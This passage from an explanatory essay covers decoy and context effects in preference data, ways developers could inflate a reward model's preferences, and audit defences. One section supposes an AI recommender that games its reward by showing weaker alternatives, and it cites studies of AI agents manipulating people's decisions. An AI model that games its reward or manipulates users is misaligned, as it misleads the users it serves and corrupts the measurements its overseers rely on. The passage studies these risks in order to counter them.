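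The most striking results for promotion came from the insurance data. For every pair among 24 policies, Tomlinson and Benson tried to make the less popular policy the favourite by adding other policies to the options. According to the fitted CDM, this was possible for 252 of the 276 pairs. The greedy method succeeded for 63 per cent of those pairs, and their own algorithm for about 90 per cent or more at every precision level they tried.

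But nobody showed these combinations to customers. The pushes were estimated from policies that customers had viewed before buying, so the estimates may partly reflect which customers looked at which policies. Searching millions of combinations for a favourable one also exploits errors in the estimates. The results show how much a designer could influence the fitted model's predictions, and real customers may be harder to influence.

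A designer who wants to exaggerate a preference seldom needs the best intervention, and a simple method found one that worked, at least in theory, in most of the insurance cases. This weakens the reassurance Tomlinson and Benson take from their hardness results, which show that the best malicious intervention is difficult to find. They also note that anyone with both the choice data and control over the options, such as an online retailer or a government, already has considerable power over people's choices.

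### A developer who wants a particular result

A developer could use these methods to make a product, a policy or a style of AI answer appear strongly preferred. She could do this without a model of context effects by running the same survey with several lists of options and publishing only the most favourable result.

Collecting only pairwise choices doesn't prevent this. Adding answers to the dataset can reverse a reward model's ranking of two existing answers even if every annotator still chooses the same way between those two, as in the earlier example with short, long and padded answers.

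Decoys may also affect judgements outside shopping. *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction* (2024) found that, in one dataset of search sessions, students rated a result 0.36 points more useful if it had a decoy, after adjusting for its rank, the task and the student. For comparison, ratings differed by 0.59 points between first and tenth place. This is a correlation, and results with decoys may have differed from the rest in other ways.

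A developer can make selective reporting harder by publishing every choice set she used, including those she dropped, drawing the added options at random, and committing to the sets in advance. Rajput and colleagues tested whether added options changed the judgements of the AI model Jev. They fixed their items, added options and analysis code before the first measurement, and recorded digital fingerprints of the files, which would expose later changes. An independent reviewer recomputed the main results from the raw responses.

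Random selection can still favour one side if the pool of options does. If the council includes each of its three extra options with a probability of one half, the average shift is half of 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.3 in favour of the park. An official who picked the options could achieve a shift of 0.8, so random selection reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. Another organisation could write the pool, but it might have its own interests or not know which options are realistic. A pool with contributions from both sides of a dispute might work better, as long as neither side can fill it with its own options.

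The order of the options also needs to be random. *A Cue's Hidden Price*, a study of AI shoppers, estimated how much more expensive the first product could be and still win half the choices. This premium was no more than 3.2 per cent for models that responded strongly to price, 14 per cent for GPT-4o mini and over 80 per cent for two models that largely ignored price. Balancing the order removes any advantage to one product, but it can hide the effect of position, because a shopper who always takes the first product will split her choices evenly and appear indifferent.

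Removing near copies of options would eliminate one of the strongest ways to shift a gap. When Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong option, the gap in favour of the correct option rose by an average of 0.36 if the paraphrase came last and 0.57 if it came first. In one collection of bank customers' requests, the paraphrase changed the model's top choice for 31 per cent of items on which both options had been plausible, compared with 14 to 16 per cent for other additions. Removing near copies isn't enough, because those other additions also had clear effects.

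Near copies can be hard to identify automatically. When Rajput and colleagues measured similarity with embeddings, 69 of 2,500 paraphrases of a wrong option were closer to the correct option. Removing options can also bias the result. An official who deletes the second car park as a near copy but keeps the playground lowers the park's lead by 0.3.

### An AI system rewarded for the preferences it infers

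An AI system might learn to exaggerate users' preferences without anyone intending it. Suppose an assistant recommends products, and its developer rewards it when users appear to strongly prefer its recommendation. If the assistant also chooses the alternatives, it can earn more reward either by finding a better product or by showing the same product beside worse ones. Training would favour whichever approach raised the measured preference more easily.

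Experiments show that algorithms can learn to steer people's choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to imitate 484 people who had chosen repeatedly between two squares, each of which sometimes gave a reward. They then trained a second algorithm, the adversary, to make the simulated people choose one particular square. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

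The trained adversary then played against 157 real people, who chose its target square 70 per cent of the time. An analyst who saw only their choices would estimate a utility gap of 0.85 between two squares that offered equal numbers of rewards. In simulations, the adversary tended to assign rewards to the target when people were likely to choose it, and to the other square when they were unlikely to. This gave people a reason to favour the target, because choosing it was rewarded more often. The simulated people chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time, more often than the real people did, so the adversary's model of human choice was useful but imperfect.

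*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* describes a competition in which teams designed reward schedules for a similar task, some using quantitative models and others using psychological principles. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that the organisers recruited 3,521 people, who each made 100 choices while a single algorithm allocated 25 rewards to each side. According to Technion UK (2025), the most effective schedule came from a computational model called CATIE. Another entry gave the favoured side a regular pattern of rewards and interrupted the pattern when people chose the other side.

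In all these experiments, the algorithms controlled the rewards while the two options stayed the same. The experiments show that an algorithm can create an apparent preference between equally generous options, but not that it could do so by adding decoys. Decoys may be less dependable, since adding a dominated itinerary generally had no effect on bookings on the flight-booking site described earlier.

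AI systems can also influence preferences through conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 233 people in which AI agents with manipulative aims shifted people's decisions about money and emotional problems. Agents with only a simple manipulative objective could be as effective as those that used established psychological strategies. People's ratings of the options also shifted, so an auditor can't use ratings as an independent check if they were collected after people talked to the same system.

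None of these studies documents a deployed AI system whose choice of options inflated the preferences it inferred. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because outsiders seldom see which options a commercial system shows or what behavior its developer rewards.

A developer can reduce the incentive by separating recommendation from measurement. The assistant would usually choose the options, but sometimes a random draw or another party would choose them, and only the user's choices in those cases would count towards the assistant's reward. The assistant would then gain nothing directly from picking weak alternatives, though users would sometimes see less useful options.

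The assistant could still influence the measurement through what it showed users beforehand. In earlier experiments, prices people had recently seen, including those on a supermarket receipt, changed their choices. An auditor could test for this by comparing established users with new ones on the same random sets, but the groups might also differ in taste.

### An algorithm that asks the most informative question

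A preference-learning algorithm can distort a utility gap even if it isn't designed to favor any answer. Such algorithms often choose questions by expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about a person's utilities once the person answers. They calculate it with a model of how people choose, so a wrong model can result in misleading questions.

Suppose an algorithm assumes the logit model and wants to learn the gap between x and y from sets of three. Only the choices of x or y give information about that gap. If q is the probability of choosing x when the person chooses one of those two, the expected information from one question is proportional to

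(1 − P(z|C)) × q (1 − q),

where z is the third option. Under IIA, q is the same whichever third option appears, so the algorithm will favour one that people rarely choose. If people choose z 30 per cent of the time, 70 of every 100 answers are informative. If z is a decoy that they choose 2 per cent of the time, 98 are. The algorithm therefore rates the set with the decoy as 40 per cent more informative, although the decoy may itself change the gap.

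If most of the available decoys favour x, asking more questions only makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer.

In De Peuter and colleagues' simulated interviews about houses, the logit model's weaker predictions are consistent with this problem but don't show that it was the cause. Each model selected its own 25 questions, and the logit model might have done worse with randomly selected ones too. The choices left for testing also differed between models.

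An analyst could check for bias by selecting some questions at random and comparing the gaps they imply with those from the algorithm's questions. A 25-question interview would be too short for a reliable comparison, so she would have to combine data from many people. Selecting questions with a context-dependent model might also help, but the algorithm would then choose sets that are informative only if that model is right.

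### Testing for a shift and reporting a range

No analysis of choice data can detect a decoy's effect if the decoy is always present. If residents never see the park and the car park without the smaller park, we can't tell from their choices what they would choose without it. An audit should therefore include the pair alone, as well as larger sets that vary in size and in which options are added. Varying the size also matters because Seshadri and colleagues proved that the CDM can't be identified from sets of a single size.

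Smaller shifts take more data to detect. Suppose an auditor compares the gap between two options in two kinds of choice set, and people choose the two options about equally often. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.3 at the usual 5 per cent threshold, she needs about 700 choices of one or the other from each kind of set. For a shift of 0.1, she needs about 6,300. A large website could collect that many choices quickly, but an auditor could not collect them from one person.

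The likelihood-ratio test comparing the logit model with the CDM can check for violations of IIA across many sets at once. A violation doesn't prove that anyone manipulated the options, since pooling people with different tastes can also produce one. Finding no violation doesn't rule out manipulation either if the developer measures preference strength in percentage points, as the sports hall example shows.

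When the choosers are AI models, an auditor can repeat each test to separate real shifts from random variation. Simply averaging the sizes of the observed shifts would overstate the effect, because random variation inflates that average. To correct for this, Rajput and colleagues ran every option set twice, squared each observed shift, and subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between the repeated runs. For example, if a gap shifts by 0.4 and the repeated runs differ by 0.2 and 0.3, the corrected square is 0.16 − (0.04 + 0.09)/2, or 0.095. They averaged the corrected squares over many items before taking the square root, because a single item gives little information.

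Their audit also shows why tests should use lists as long as those used in practice. With two options, the model picked the correct one 85.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers added unrelated options until there were 255, accuracy fell to 81.4 per cent, and on difficult items the gap moved against the correct option by an average of 0.31. A developer could therefore make a model judge's preferences look weaker by adding unrelated options, even if the judge almost never chose them.

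A single estimate doesn't show this variation, so an analyst should report the range of gaps across the option sets she tested. In the council example, she would report a range of 0.65 to 1.65, the options behind each figure, and a margin for sampling error. The context effects don't matter for a collective decision that would be the same at both ends of the range. If the decision would change, the council can't justify it by citing one figure from the middle.

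Some figures in such a range will only be limits. *A Cue's Hidden Price* raised the price of a product with a marketing claim until the AI shopper chose it only half the time. If the product still won at the highest price tested, the paper reported that price as a lower bound and left it out of the ranking. For GPT-4o, six kinds of wording each won at least 95 per cent of choices at equal prices, but the premium needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. For one popularity claim, the premium was 12.9 per cent overall, but estimates for individual product pairs ranged from 10 per cent to more than 26.

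A developer can also manipulate a range by testing only similar option sets to make it narrow, or by adding a bizarre set to make it too wide to support any conclusion. Whoever chooses the sets should therefore do so before seeing any results and explain why people would plausibly face those sets.
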